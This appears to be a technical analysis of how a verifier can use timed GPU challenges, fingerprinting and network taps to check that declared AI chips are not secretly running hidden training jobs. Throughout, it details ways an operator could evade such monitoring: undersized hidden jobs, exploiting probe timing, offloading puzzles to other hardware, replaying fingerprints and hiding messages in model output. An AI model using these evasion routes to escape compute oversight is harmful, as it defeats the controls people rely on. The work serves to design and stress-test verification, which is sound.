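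Using easier hash puzzles can reduce the computation needed for each decision. Twenty solutions that average one second each take a tenth as much work as twenty that average ten seconds, with the same relative variation in solving time. But each decision then covers about 20 seconds of computation instead of 200. Network delays also make up a larger share of each response time, so they are more likely to hide a small slowdown.

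Sending residency probes once an hour instead of once a minute would reduce an unused H100's average power only from about 126 W to 122 W, and would free no memory. To reduce the burden on a working chip, the verifier has to shrink the dataset. Cutting it from 60 GB to 30 GB on an 80 GB card would leave 50 GB for the permitted job, enough for the compressed Qwen2.5-72B and a small cache, but a hidden job could also use that space. Halving the dataset would also halve the expected delay if the operator moved all of it to the host's memory.

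## How predictable are the answers, and how soon do they reveal a change?

Sending fewer challenges saves energy but gives the verifier fewer answers to base a decision on. The number it needs depends on how much answer times vary when a chip has no other work. Monfared and colleagues rate detection as slow for hash and matrix puzzles, medium for delay functions and instant for the residency test, but they give no figures for these speeds or for the rates of false positives and false negatives. Some of these figures can be calculated for hash and matrix puzzles, because their solving times follow an exponential distribution.

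### Adding up solving times

Suppose a chip solves λ puzzles per second on average, and the verifier adds up n solving times to get a total, S. The solving times are independent and exponentially distributed, so S follows a Gamma distribution and 2λS follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, which any statistics program can compute.

The verifier chooses λ_min, the slowest rate it will tolerate, and α, the risk of wrongly rejecting an operator who is exactly at that rate. In the appendix to their paper, Monfared and colleagues have the verifier accept the answers if

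S ≤ χ²(2n, 1 − α) / (2 × λ_min) + n × t₀.

Here χ²(2n, 1 − α) is the value that a chi-squared variable stays below with probability 1 − α. The term t₀ is the allowance for network delay on each answer. If the slowest tolerable average is 10 seconds, n is 20 and α is 5%, the chi-squared value is 55.8. The total may then reach 279 seconds, an average of 13.9 seconds per answer, plus the network allowance.

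The rule in the paper's main text caps the average at 1/λ_min, or 10 seconds here, without the margin for bad luck that the appendix threshold includes. With 20 answers, an operator whose true average is exactly 10 seconds would fail by chance 47% of the time, and even a chip with a true average of 8 seconds would fail 13% of the time. Collecting more answers would only move the first figure closer to 50%.

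That room also helps an operator hide a job. With 20 answers and a 5% false-alarm rate, a verifier would miss a job that takes 37.5% of a chip's capacity (a 1.6-fold slowdown) about 30% of the time. The miss rate falls to 5% when the slowdown is about 2.1-fold. Keeping both false alarms and misses to 1% requires a 2.9-fold slowdown. Monfared and colleagues' guideline of about 20 solutions is therefore enough to catch a chip running at half speed or less, but it is not reliable for smaller slowdowns.

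### How many answers are enough?

The logarithm of the total time has a standard deviation of roughly 1/√n, however fast the chip is. A job that makes solving times r times as long shifts that logarithm by ln r. For 1% false alarms, the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the normal value, and for 1% misses it has to be 2.33 below the slowed one. The shift must therefore cover 4.65 standard deviations, which gives

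n ≈ (4.65 / ln r)².

The table applies this to a puzzle that an otherwise idle chip solves in 10 seconds on average. The last column assumes the other job runs throughout.

| Capacity the other job takes | Average solving time | Answers needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 seconds | 46 | 15 minutes |
| 37.5% | 16 seconds | 99 | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 12.5 seconds | about 440 | 1.5 hours |
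| 10% | 11.1 seconds | about 1,950 | 6 hours |

Easier puzzles would shorten these times but make errors in the network allowance more serious. If puzzles average 1 second and the true delay is 0.1 seconds longer than t₀, the chip appears to be using 9% of its capacity for another job. Data transfer also limits matrix puzzles, because each answer comes with a 4.3 GB matrix. Sending 440 of them, or 1.9 TB, takes 25 minutes over a 10-gigabit link.

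The verifier can instead fix the length of the test and count the answers. The number of answers in t seconds follows a Poisson distribution with mean λt. Monfared and colleagues suggest a window long enough to expect at least 10 answers at the slowest tolerable rate. To keep the false-alarm rate α below 5% in a 10-answer window, the verifier would accept five or more answers. An operator exactly at the limit would then fail 2.9% of the time, but a chip at half that speed would average five answers and pass 56% of the time. Reducing both error rates to 1% takes a window with about 65 expected answers at the slowest tolerable rate, or 11 minutes for 10-second puzzles.

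A fixed window also ends on schedule if the operator stops answering, whereas a verifier who waits for the 46th answer might wait forever.

### One round of a delay function

Because the work in a delay function is fixed, one batch may be enough for a decision, depending on the run-to-run variation.

A job that takes 20% of the chip makes the batch take 25% longer. If batch times follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is a fixed percentage of the average, the verifier can detect this slowdown in one round, with 1% false alarms and 1% misses, when that percentage is below about 4.8%. For a job that takes half the chip, it only needs to be below 14%. A batch that normally takes 30 seconds and meets the 4.8% limit would reveal the 20% job in 37.5 seconds, whereas 10-second hash puzzles need an hour and a half.

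Monfared and colleagues describe the spread of their delay times as narrow but don't give a standard deviation. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) give one for a similar experiment in *SAGE*. They designed a timed challenge that keeps all of an A100's general-purpose arithmetic units busy, to check that nobody has tampered with the program running on the chip. Over 100 runs, it took an average of 0.4941 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds, or 0.18%. They set the detection threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds. Adding one useless instruction to a loop of 428 raised the average by 0.7% to 0.4977 seconds, which is above the threshold.

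These runs show how steady a GPU can be when the amount of work is fixed, but each lasted half a second and all were on a single chip.

### Waiting for a residency probe

When an operator has moved the whole dataset out of GPU memory, one late answer can reveal it, because the delay of more than 350 milliseconds is large compared with the usual variation. But the verifier can't detect the change until it sends a probe, and most of the detection time is spent waiting for the next one.

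The gaps in the experiments were spread uniformly between 0 and 120 seconds. As they averaged 60 seconds, one might expect an average wait of 30 seconds after a change. It is actually 40, because a change at a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. In general, the average wait is

(average of the squared gap) / (2 × average gap) = 4,800 / 120 = 40 seconds.

"Instant" detection of a lasting change means a wait of up to 120 seconds, followed by an answer in about a second.

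Monfared and colleagues considered exponentially distributed gaps and saw no practical advantage in them. Paxson (1998) generally prefers them in *Framework for IP Performance Metrics*, a guide to measuring internet traffic, because nobody can anticipate the next measurement. Paxson notes that with uniform gaps, the next measurement becomes highly predictable once the maximum gap has almost passed. If the maximum is 120 seconds and 110 have passed without a probe, the operator knows that one will arrive within 10.

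The operator can also exploit the start of each gap. Just after a probe, the chance that the next one arrives in any given second is 1 in 120 with uniform gaps, but always 1 in 60 with exponential gaps of the same average length. Suppose an operator deletes the dataset from GPU memory after every probe, uses the space, and restores the data from a copy in the host's memory within 10 seconds. A uniform schedule catches this in 8.3% of gaps, and an exponential one in 15.4%. On average, the operator gets about two minutes of use in total before being caught under the uniform schedule, and one minute under the exponential.

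Exponential gaps take longer on average to reveal a lasting change than the uniform schedule does. With an average gap of 60 seconds, the expected wait is also 60 seconds, and about one wait in seven exceeds two minutes. Shortening the average gap to 40 seconds cuts the expected wait to 40 seconds, matching the uniform schedule, but requires 50% more probes. The main reason to randomise the probes is that an operator may try to dodge them, so the extra probes seem justified, especially as each takes little of the chip's time.

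### Why identical chips run at different speeds

All these calculations assume that the verifier knows how fast an honest chip should run. GPUs of the same model run at different speeds, partly because of small manufacturing differences. Each chip adjusts its clock speed to stay within its power and temperature limits, and some chips reach those limits at lower speeds than others.

In *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022) ran the same matrix multiplication on most of the GPUs in five large computing clusters. Within a typical cluster, run times varied by 7–9% excluding outliers, and the slowest chips took 1.5 times as long as the median. In one comparison, two chips at the same temperature and nearly the same power settled at clock speeds of 1,327 and 1,440 MHz, which made the first 8% slower. Run times for a memory-limited program varied by only about 1%,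 which suggests these differences would affect the residency test much less than the compute puzzles.

Newer chips have the same problem. In *PRISM* (2025), Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues tested more than 20,000 GPUs in Meta's data centres and found differences of 1.6–14% between chips running the same multiplication. They also recorded average clock speeds from about 945 to 1,980 MHz across 286,212 fully loaded H100s, a 2.1-fold range. Those chips were probably running different jobs, which need different amounts of power, so a single puzzle would show a narrower range. Still, a chip stuck near the bottom of that range would take about as long to answer a compute challenge as one that spends half its time on something else.

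Collecting more answers doesn't help with a constant difference in speed. The test with 440 answers has a 1% false-alarm rate for a chip of exactly the expected speed. For an honest chip that takes 9% longer than expected, the rate is about 32%, and it rises further as the verifier collects more answers. The problem is worse with a delay function. If the alarm were set 5% above the model's typical time, the same chip would fail nearly every round.

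The verifier could instead compare each chip's times with its own past times. Sinha and colleagues found that a single GPU's times varied between runs by a median of 0.12% and 0.44% on two clusters of NVIDIA chips, and by 6.06% on a cluster of AMD chips. Slow chips also tended to stay slow, and eight of the ten worst at matrix multiplication were outliers in a training test too. *GEM* (2026) likewise found that the slowest and fastest GPUs in a server stayed the same when the amount of work changed.

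Other measurements are less reassuring. Golden and colleagues found variation of 1–6.5% when they repeated multiplications on one GPU, and temperature limits caused 76% of the changes in clock speed they recorded. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (Devraj, Bowen and Singh, 2026) found that the slowest GPU in a group changed from one exchange of data to the next during training. The measurements disagree partly because their timescales differ. Devraj and colleagues measured differences of hundreds to thousands of microseconds, which mostly average out over a 30-second batch, whereas a chip that grows hotter over an afternoon stays slow for the whole batch.

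Fixing the clock speed removes some of this variation. When Devraj and colleagues did this on four A100s, the GPUs spent less time waiting for one another but still waited, and the lower clock settings slowed training by up to 14%. Temperature also depends on where a chip sits. In *Lit Silicon* (2025), the clock speeds of four GPUs in one server differed by about 6%, and the hotter chips generally ran slower. According to *GEM*, the operating system's scheduling, competition for the PCIe link and virtualisation (software that divides a machine among users) can also change how long a job takes.

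If the verifier measures a separate baseline for each chip, an operator can make a chip look slow by lowering its clock or running a second job during the measurement. The operator can later restore full speed and use the difference for hidden work. The verifier could reduce this risk by supervising the first measurement and rejecting any chip that is much slower than others of its model. It would also have to update the baseline as chips age and conditions change, without including the slowdown from a hidden job that grows gradually.

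### False alarms across 100,000 GPUs

A small error rate produces many errors in a large fleet. If a verifier tests 100,000 GPUs once a minute, it makes 144 million decisions a day. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 1.44 million false alarms a day against honest operators. Ivanov and colleagues' rate of about 0.5% would still produce about 720,000.

To get only one false alarm a day, the verifier needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 144 million. If answer times followed a bell curve, the threshold would be about 5.7 standard deviations above the average. But real answer times include rare long delays that a bell curve leaves out. Golden and colleagues found that the slowest exchanges between servers could take up to ten times as long as the average one, and an outside verifier's messages travel further.

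A few hundred measurements can't show how often such delays occur. Monfared and colleagues made 550 residency measurements. Even if all of them had been of datasets in GPU memory and none had been late, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly still be 0.5%.

Hash puzzles are better suited to strict thresholds, because theory predicts how often an idle chip will find answers slowly by chance. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1 in 144 million, while still missing a half-speed chip 1% of the time, raises the number of answers needed from 46 to about 120. However, this prediction accounts only for the randomness of the search, not for changes in the chip's speed.

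Ivanov and colleagues handle a false alarm by rerunning the test. For an AI chip, an immediate retest proves little, because the operator can first pause the hidden job and, in a residency test, copy 60 GB back into GPU memory in about a second. The verifier should therefore wait for the next random probe and raise the alarm only if that answer is late too. If the gaps between probes are uniformly distributed, this increases the average detection time from 40 to 100 seconds and the longest from 2 minutes to 4.

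If one honest answer in 10,000 is late, the verifier will see 14,400 late answers a day across the fleet. Two in a row would happen only once or twice a day if the delays were independent. But a network fault lasting several minutes can delay many answers in a row from thousands of GPUs. The verifier could recognise such a fault by sending small messages that need no GPU work and checking whether the replies are also late. An operator could delay those replies on purpose, so an agreement would also have to limit how often a bad connection counts as an excuse.

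### Deciding as the answers arrive

A verifier doesn't have to choose the number of answers in advance. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which updates the evidence after each observation and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In *Sequential Life Tests in the Exponential Case* (1955), Epstein and Sobel applied the test to exponentially distributed times, with product lifetimes in mind.

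Suppose the verifier wants to know whether a chip averages 10 seconds per puzzle or 20. Each answer time T gets a score equal to the logarithm of how much more likely T is for the slower chip:

score = ln(10/20) + (1/10 − 1/20) × T = −0.69 + 0.05 × T.

An answer after 8 seconds scores −0.29, and one after 30 seconds scores +0.81. The verifier adds up the scores and, for error rates of about 1%, declares the chip slow if the total reaches +4.6 or normal if it reaches −4.6. On average, this takes about 18 answers for a slow chip and 25 for a normal one, compared with 46 in a fixed-length test.

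The SPRT ends with a single verdict, but a hidden job can start at any time. For continuous monitoring, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM. It uses the same scores but never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + score).

This floor keeps the total near zero while the chip runs normally, so the total starts to climb soon after a job slows the chip down. Without the floor, a month of normal running would build up a large negative total, and a hidden job could run for a long time before the total became positive. The verifier raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

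Xie and colleagues give a formula for the delay when false alarms are rare. If the verifier can accept one false alarm in every A answers, the threshold is ln A, and the average delay in answers is about

ln A / D,

where D is the average score per answer after the change. For a job that takes half the chip, D is 0.31, and for one that takes a fifth, it is 0.027.

With 10-second puzzles, 100,000 GPUs return about 864 million answers a day. For one false alarm a day across the fleet, the threshold is ln(864,000,000), or 20.6. The verifier would then detect a half-speed chip after about 67 answers (22 minutes) and a job taking a fifth of a chip after about 770 answers (2.7 hours). These are good results for such a low false-alarm rate, but they again assume that each chip's normal speed is known exactly.

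In the version tuned to a 20% job, scores average zero when answers take 11.2 seconds. A chip that is permanently slower than that will eventually trigger an alarm, even if heat is the only cause. An operator whose hidden job takes less than about 10% of the chip can keep answer times below 11.2 seconds, and alarms will remain rare however long the job runs. Tuning the procedure to smaller jobs would catch more of them, but smaller differences between honest chips would also trigger alarms.

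Because a large training run slows many chips at once, the verifier can count their answers together. If 1,000 GPUs each solve six puzzles a minute, the verifier expects 6,000 answers every minute, with a standard deviation of about 77. A job that takes 20% of every chip reduces this to 4,800, or 15 standard deviations below the expected count. The verifier can therefore detect in one minute a slowdown that would take hours to detect on a single chip. Differences between individual chips also matter less, since the verifier needs to know only their combined speed. A cooling fault that slows every chip by 3% would still remove 180 answers a minute, or 2.3 standard deviations. An alarm that triggers below 5,400 answers a minute would leave room for such faults and still catch the 20% job almost every time.

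## Can the answer be computed on other hardware?

All these calculations hold only if the tested GPU computed the answers. An operator can invalidate them by offloading the puzzles to other hardware, which helps the operator most when that hardware is cheap and useless for training, or when the verifier doesn't know it exists.

Monfared and colleagues try to deter offloading by choosing puzzles that suit GPUs. In a table, they rate resistance to offloading as high for the hash puzzle and the residency test, and medium for the matrix puzzle and the delay function. In the text, however, they describe the matrix puzzle's resistance as "very high". Their ratings for the three compute puzzles are based on argument, because they timed each puzzle only on the GPU under test.

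### Hashing on mining chips and CPUs

Bitcoin miners started with CPUs in 2009, moved to GPUs in 2010 and switched to purpose-built chips from 2013. The Antminer S21, a mining machine from 2024, computes about 200 trillion hashes a second and draws 3,500 W. A GPU computes a few billion hashes a second, and the S21 does a few thousand times as much hashing per watt. The S21 can't train a model, but an operator who used it to answer Bitcoin-style puzzles would free a whole GPU cluster for training at little cost.

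Ethash, the puzzle Ethereum used until 2022, was much harder to speed up. Each attempt reads about 8 KB from random places in a dataset of several gigabytes, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. An RTX 3090 reads 936 GB per second, which allows about 114 million attempts a second. The Antminer E9, a purpose-built machine from 2022, made 2,400 million attempts a second. It was about 20 times as fast as the RTX 3090 but only about three times as fast per watt, because it also needs fast memory.

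Argon2id should limit purpose-built chips in the same way, but less so at the 1 MB per attempt that Monfared and colleagues use. Argon2id's specification recommends two memory settings, the smaller of which is 64 MB. A chip designer can fit many 1 MB blocks of fast memory next to the arithmetic units, but far fewer 64 MB blocks.

CPUs may be the bigger problem. Websites check passwords on CPUs and attackers guess them on GPUs, so Argon2 was designed to reduce the GPU's advantage. But a verifier wants a puzzle that a GPU solves much faster than any other hardware.

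By a rough estimate, the GPU's advantage could be small. Each attempt writes 1 MB and reads about as much, so a T4's bandwidth of 320 GB per second allows at most about 150,000 attempts a second. A modern CPU core can fill perhaps 1 to 2 GB a second with Argon2id blocks, so a server with 128 cores could make 130,000 to 260,000 attempts a second, provided its caches hold the working data. One such server might replace a T4, and six to twelve might replace an H100.

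Raising the memory to 64 MB per attempt would push the CPU's work out of its caches. A large server's main memory delivers around 500 GB per second, about a seventh of the H100's bandwidth but still more than the T4's. The parallelism the puzzle demands makes offloading easier, because any number of small machines can share the search without communicating. Monfared and colleagues nevertheless base the high rating on this parallelism.

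### Squaring on faster processors

The best public speeds for repeated squaring come from LCS35, a time-lock puzzle that Rivest set in 1999 and expected to take 35 years. Solving it required about 79.7 trillion squarings modulo a number of about 2,048 bits. In 2019, Bernard Fabrot solved it after about three and a half years of computing on an ordinary desktop CPU, and a team called Cryptophage solved it in about two months with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for one task.

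These durations work out to about 1.4 microseconds per squaring on the CPU and 65 nanoseconds on the FPGA. The table applies these per-squaring times to the delay tests' chains of 2^20 steps.

| Hardware | One chain | 256 chains |
|---|---|---|
| One CPU core | 1.5 seconds | 6.2 minutes |
| 64 CPU cores | 1.5 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| One FPGA | 0.07 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 16 FPGAs | 0.07 seconds | 1.1 seconds |

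Extra cores can't shorten a single chain, but the 256 chains never exchange results, so an operator can run four on each of 64 cores. The FPGA finishes one chain about 20 times faster than a CPU core does, but 64 cores finish the whole batch sooner than one FPGA.

A single GPU thread is slower than any of these. A T4 runs at up to about 1.6 GHz and multiplies 32-bit numbers, while Fabrot's CPU ran at up to 4 GHz and multiplied 64-bit numbers. One 64-bit multiplication is equivalent to four 32-bit ones, so one thread would need at least ten times as long per squaring as the CPU core. Splitting each squaring among 32 threads recovers some of that time. A custom chip would normally be faster than an FPGA, so its lead over the GPU would be even larger.

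The GPU's strength is running many chains at once. Based on the number of multiplications in each squaring, an ideal program on a T4 could do roughly 300 million squarings a second, compared with about 46 million for 64 of Fabrot's cores. About seven 64-core servers could therefore replace a T4, and roughly four times as many could replace an H100. Newer CPUs and better programs would reduce the number of servers needed in both cases.

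Monfared and colleagues propose tuning the number of chains, the number of steps and the size of N to favour GPUs. Adding chains helps because substitute hardware then needs more total throughput, but adding steps doesn't, because it slows all hardware in proportion. The sequential structure is good at preventing an operator from finishing faster by adding machines, but it gives no advantage to a chip that is slow at each step.

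### Matrix multiplication on other chips

CPUs are much further behind at multiplying matrices. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) gives the peak speed of AMD's 192-core EPYC 9965 as about 27 trillion 32-bit operations a second. The H100's tensor cores do nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so replacing one H100 would take about 37 of these CPUs. Some Intel server chips include small matrix units, so an operator would need fewer of those.

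Companies already train AI on chips built for matrix multiplication, such as Google's TPUs. An operator who owned enough of these chips to answer the puzzles could train a model on them directly, so offloading gains less than it does with a Bitcoin mining machine. This makes the matrix puzzle the best candidate for strong resistance to offloading, at least where an agreement counts all AI accelerators.

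Several weaker GPUs can still split the search between them. At the speeds Basu measured on Pearl, four RTX 3090 gaming cards would slightly outpace one AMD MI300X, a data-centre GPU. An agreement that counts only data-centre chips would leave gaming cards available as substitutes.

For the residency test, a slow link matters only if the GPU has to fetch the data. Another machine with its own copy of the dataset could compute the digest and send back a few dozen bytes. At 500 GB per second, a CPU server reads 60 GB in 120 milliseconds, only about 100 milliseconds longer than an H100 takes. The experiment didn't measure how fast such a server hashes, which would determine whether its answer arrived on time.

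| Challenge | Monfared and colleagues' rating | CPUs | Purpose-built chips | Several weaker GPUs | Equal GPU elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | High | Perhaps one large server per T4 | Probably a modest advantage | Can share the search | Can answer |
| Matrix puzzle | Medium (table), very high (text) | Dozens per H100 | AI accelerators | Can share the search | Can answer |
| Delay function | Medium | About seven servers per T4 | Much faster per chain | Can share the chains | Can answer |
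| Residency test | High | Not measured | Not measured | Must split the dataset | Can answer with its own copy |

These estimates suggest that the matrix puzzle should be rated higher than the hash puzzle against CPUs and specialised chips. None of the four puzzles alone can rule out that another equally capable GPU computed the answer.

### An equal GPU somewhere else

A remote chip identical to the tested one solves the puzzle at the same speed, so only the time taken to send the puzzle and return the answer can reveal its use. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 km of optical fibre and back, so a chip 5,000 km away adds at least 50 milliseconds. That is 0.5% of a 10-second puzzle, and chips of the same model often differ in speed by far more.

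The operator only has to send the helper a short seed, and the helper only has to return a short digest. The matrix puzzle also needs little data transfer, even though its product is 4.3 GB, because the helper can return just the number of the successful attempt and the tested GPU can repeat that one multiplication.

Monfared and colleagues say that outsourcing to GPUs of the same model is acceptable under their threat model. That is reasonable if the verifier only wants to know that somebody spent a certain amount of GPU time, but much less reasonable if the verifier wants to know what a particular cluster was doing.

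Training a large model requires chips that exchange data quickly, whereas each puzzle needs only one chip. An operator who rented a thousand undeclared GPUs scattered around the world would struggle to train a large model on them directly, but could use them to answer a thousand separate puzzles and leave a tightly connected cluster free for training. At $2 an hour per GPU, renting them for 30 days would cost $1.44 million.

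### Challenging every GPU at once

A verifier can stop declared GPUs from helping one another by challenging them all at the same moment, each with its own puzzle. Suppose there are N declared GPUs and each puzzle takes a share s of a chip's capacity until the deadline. If the operator also has h undeclared GPUs of the same kind, then

spare capacity ≤ N + h − s × N.

If an operator has 1,000 declared GPUs and no others, and the puzzles take 80% of each chip, at most 200 GPUs' worth of capacity remains, however the operator distributes the work. A hundred undeclared GPUs would raise this to 300, so the method still depends on finding undeclared hardware by other means.

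The timing of challenges matters most when they are short. If each GPU gets a half-second matrix puzzle once a minute and the puzzles arrive one after another, a single helper chip could answer for up to 120 GPUs. If all the puzzles arrive together, each needs its own chip during that half-second.

The residency test needs a separate random dataset for every GPU, because otherwise one helper could answer for many chips from a single copy. A helper with 80 GB of memory can hold only one 60 GB dataset, and has to hold it all the time. Memory-based challenges therefore tie up a helper between probes, even when different GPUs are probed at different times.

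*SAGE* uses a similar idea for servers with several GPUs. The verifier starts its test program on each GPU in turn, from fastest to slowest, and keeps each one occupied. By the end, no GPU in the server is available to run part of another's test. The method covers only hardware the verifier knows about.

### Limiting and recording network traffic

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) explores using external networking equipment to limit bandwidth. Such limits can make it impractical to spread a training run over many machines, because training moves huge amounts of data. They hardly affect offloading, because a 32-byte digest takes about a quarter of a millisecond to send even at 1 megabit per second.

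To block offloading, the verifier would have to cut the connection completely or account for every message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway with network taps on the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. A request to a remote computer would then leave a record that the operator had to explain.

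An operator could hide a short message inside ordinary traffic, such as a language model's output. Small rounding differences can change the text a model produces, so an auditor who can't reproduce the output exactly can't rule out a hidden signal. Cankaya shows how to rule out much of this hidden signalling by recomputing outputs bit for bit. A gateway at the edge of the site also can't detect a helper inside the site. Detecting one would require taps on the internal network or a separate way to occupy every chip at the site.

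### Fingerprints of a GPU model

A verifier might also check what kind of chip produced an answer. The rounding that complicates checks of the matrix puzzle can help, because it depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Different GPU models group their additions differently, so the same calculation can give slightly different results. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024) traces the use of such differences as hardware fingerprints to work by Schlögl and colleagues in 2021.

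Monfared and colleagues add this idea to the residency test. The GPU runs a fixed series of neural-network layers in several batch shapes. The program hashes the small numerical differences into an identifier, then uses it as the key for the mask applied to the dataset. A different GPU model should produce a different key and therefore a wrong answer.

Because the layers and the input are fixed, every GPU of the same model produces the same identifier. An operator could compute it once and use it on any hardware. Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that the identifier is "not a secure binding". A fresh input for each challenge would prevent simple copying, but the operator could still compute the identifier on the tested GPU and send the rest of the work elsewhere.

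Other hardware can also imitate the rounding. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, built software models of several generations of tensor cores and refined them until they matched the real chips bit for bit on about 10 million random inputs. Cankaya extended this approach to parts of a language model, using a program that runs entirely on a CPU to reproduce results from the A100, L40, L40S and H100. In the most complex part, the attention block, none of 71 million intermediate values differed. Cankaya expects the emulation to need at least ten times as much computation as the raw arithmetic. A tight deadline could therefore expose a CPU emulating a large calculation, but the CPU would have plenty of time to emulate a small fingerprint calculation.

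The numerical results also depend on the software. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they shift with the program that runs a model and with that program's method of computing attention. When Cankaya compared versions 11.8 and 12.1 of NVIDIA's CUDA software, the model's internal values differed by 1–5%. A verifier would have to keep the software version fixed, or an honest operator could fail the test after an update.

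Cankaya also confirmed that different cards of the same model give identical results under the same conditions. Rounding can therefore show that a card is an H100 but can't distinguish it from other H100s.

### Fingerprints of a single chip

Tiny manufacturing differences affect timing even when two chips give the same results. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) used the timing of drawing operations to tell apart otherwise identical GPUs. Several papers from 2026 apply similar ideas to AI chips.

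*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measures how long each streaming multiprocessor, a block of GPU cores, takes to read from different parts of memory. Blocks further from the data take longer to read it, which gives each chip a characteristic map of delays. Over six hours at full load, an RTX 5090's map typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay.

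Alpay and Alpay's identity test reached 100% accuracy, but it compared only two chips of different models, an RTX 5090 with 170 multiprocessors and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188. The classifier sorted 358 measurements, one for each multiprocessor, but they came from a sample of only two GPUs. They state that they did not test chips of the same model and rely on earlier research for that. They used three other GPUs, a V100, an H200 and a B200, to show that memory layouts differ between generations.

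Alpay and Başaran (2026) compared two L40s in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*. The chips' average latencies were nearly identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but their latency maps had a correlation of only 0.63. A classifier told the two apart every time, even after the researchers removed the difference in averages, though the test included only these two chips.

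Tee and Happel (2026) tested 24 H200s in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. Their program makes the multiprocessors race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed. The verifier sends a seed that determines which threads take part and how long each one waits. Ten runs on each GPU with each of two seeds gave 480 fingerprints. A single 2.9-second run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. The 95% confidence interval for the two-run figure starts at 98.5%, so the result doesn't show that errors would be rare among 100,000 chips.

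An operator who controls the software can record a fixed timing map once and replay it later with a little noise. Alpay and Alpay argue that a helper can't reproduce the enrolled chip's map, but their argument assumes the measurements are genuine. Seeds address the replay problem by letting the verifier ask for a response the operator hasn't seen before.

However, the verifier must record the expected response to each seed in advance. Tee and Happel used eight runs per seed. At that rate, hourly checks for a year would need 8,760 seeds and about 56 hours of measurements on every GPU. Tee and Happel also list as open questions whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes, and whether an operator could simulate a chip well enough to fake its response.

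Even a perfect fingerprint wouldn't show which chip solved a separate puzzle. The tested GPU could spend 2.9 seconds proving its identity while another chip worked on the puzzle. The verifier would need a challenge that combines the two tasks so that they can't be split between chips. These experiments tested only identification. Noise makes a combined challenge difficult to design, because changing one digit of a fingerprint completely changes its hash.

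### A program that checks itself

The tamper check in *SAGE* is designed to leave no time for extra work on an A100. Its program computes a checksum over its own code, which it reads in an unpredictable order. It also uses all of the chip's registers, the small stores that hold numbers during a calculation. If an operator adds instructions or runs another job, the answer should arrive late or be wrong.

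The test that detected a single added instruction, with a threshold 2.3 milliseconds above the average, used a version of the program that lacked an important protection. Without that protection, an operator could run an altered copy that reads the original code and produces the right checksum. To prevent this, the program must keep rewriting some of its own instructions. A version that does this reached only 75% of the GPU's peak speed, which leaves idle time for other work. A further change restored full speed, but each run took 12.4 seconds and a server CPU needed 497 seconds to check it.

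*SAGE* also reports that a hand-optimised checksum ran about 3.3 times as fast as a version built with NVIDIA's standard tools on the same chip. If a verifier set the deadline using ordinary compiled code, an operator with hand-optimised code could meet it with most of the chip to spare, even without a helper.

The design assumes that the verifier's program runs in a protected area of the same machine and knows the GPU's exact model and clock speed. Monfared and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly broken such protected areas. The design also assumes that network delay would reveal a distant GPU computing the answer. But 2.3 milliseconds is enough for a round trip to a GPU about 230 km away, if that GPU is as fast and nothing else delays the message. For a 10-second batch with a 1% margin, the distance is 10,000 km.

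Detecting closer helpers requires much finer timing. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* reports that reading another server's memory over a fast network takes 1–2 microseconds, compared with 70–200 nanoseconds for local memory. A probe at the server's own network connection might detect that difference in a single memory read, although nobody has demonstrated this between servers. The difference would be undetectable in a half-second compute puzzle, because *SAGE*'s run times had a standard deviation of 900 microseconds.

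## What can a verifier conclude about how the chips were used?

If the verifier knows that the tested GPU computed every answer itself, it can estimate from the answer times how much of the chip was busy with another job, but not what that job was. A training run, a chatbot and a weather simulation delay the answers equally if they take the same share of the chip. Monfared and colleagues don't describe any of their contention tests as a training run, so their results can't show whether training leaves a distinctive pattern.

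A verifier can narrow down what else the chips are running by using several kinds of challenge. If matrix puzzles slow down a lot and delay functions hardly at all, the other job probably consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which makes video rendering unlikely. But training and inference both fit that description, as do some scientific simulations. The operator can also add pointless work to a hidden job to change how much each challenge slows down.

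A large training run switches between computing and exchanging data about once a second, and this cycle is one of the clearest signs of training. Long puzzles obscure it, since a 10-second puzzle averages over about ten cycles. A rapid series of very short delay functions might reveal the cycle, because their running times vary little, but Monfared and colleagues didn't try this.

Timings also can't reveal chips that the verifier doesn't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats undeclared uses of declared clusters and undeclared clusters as separate problems. Challenges help only with declared clusters, because a GPU's answer contains no information about a second cluster in another building.

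Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for hidden chips to become unworkable before other parts of an agreement do, as dangerous AI needs less computation. They report that the research group Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it had traced 15.7 million to an owner. They estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities only above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Shavit estimates that about 1,000 H100s could train a model like PaLM in about a month if they ran at top speed.

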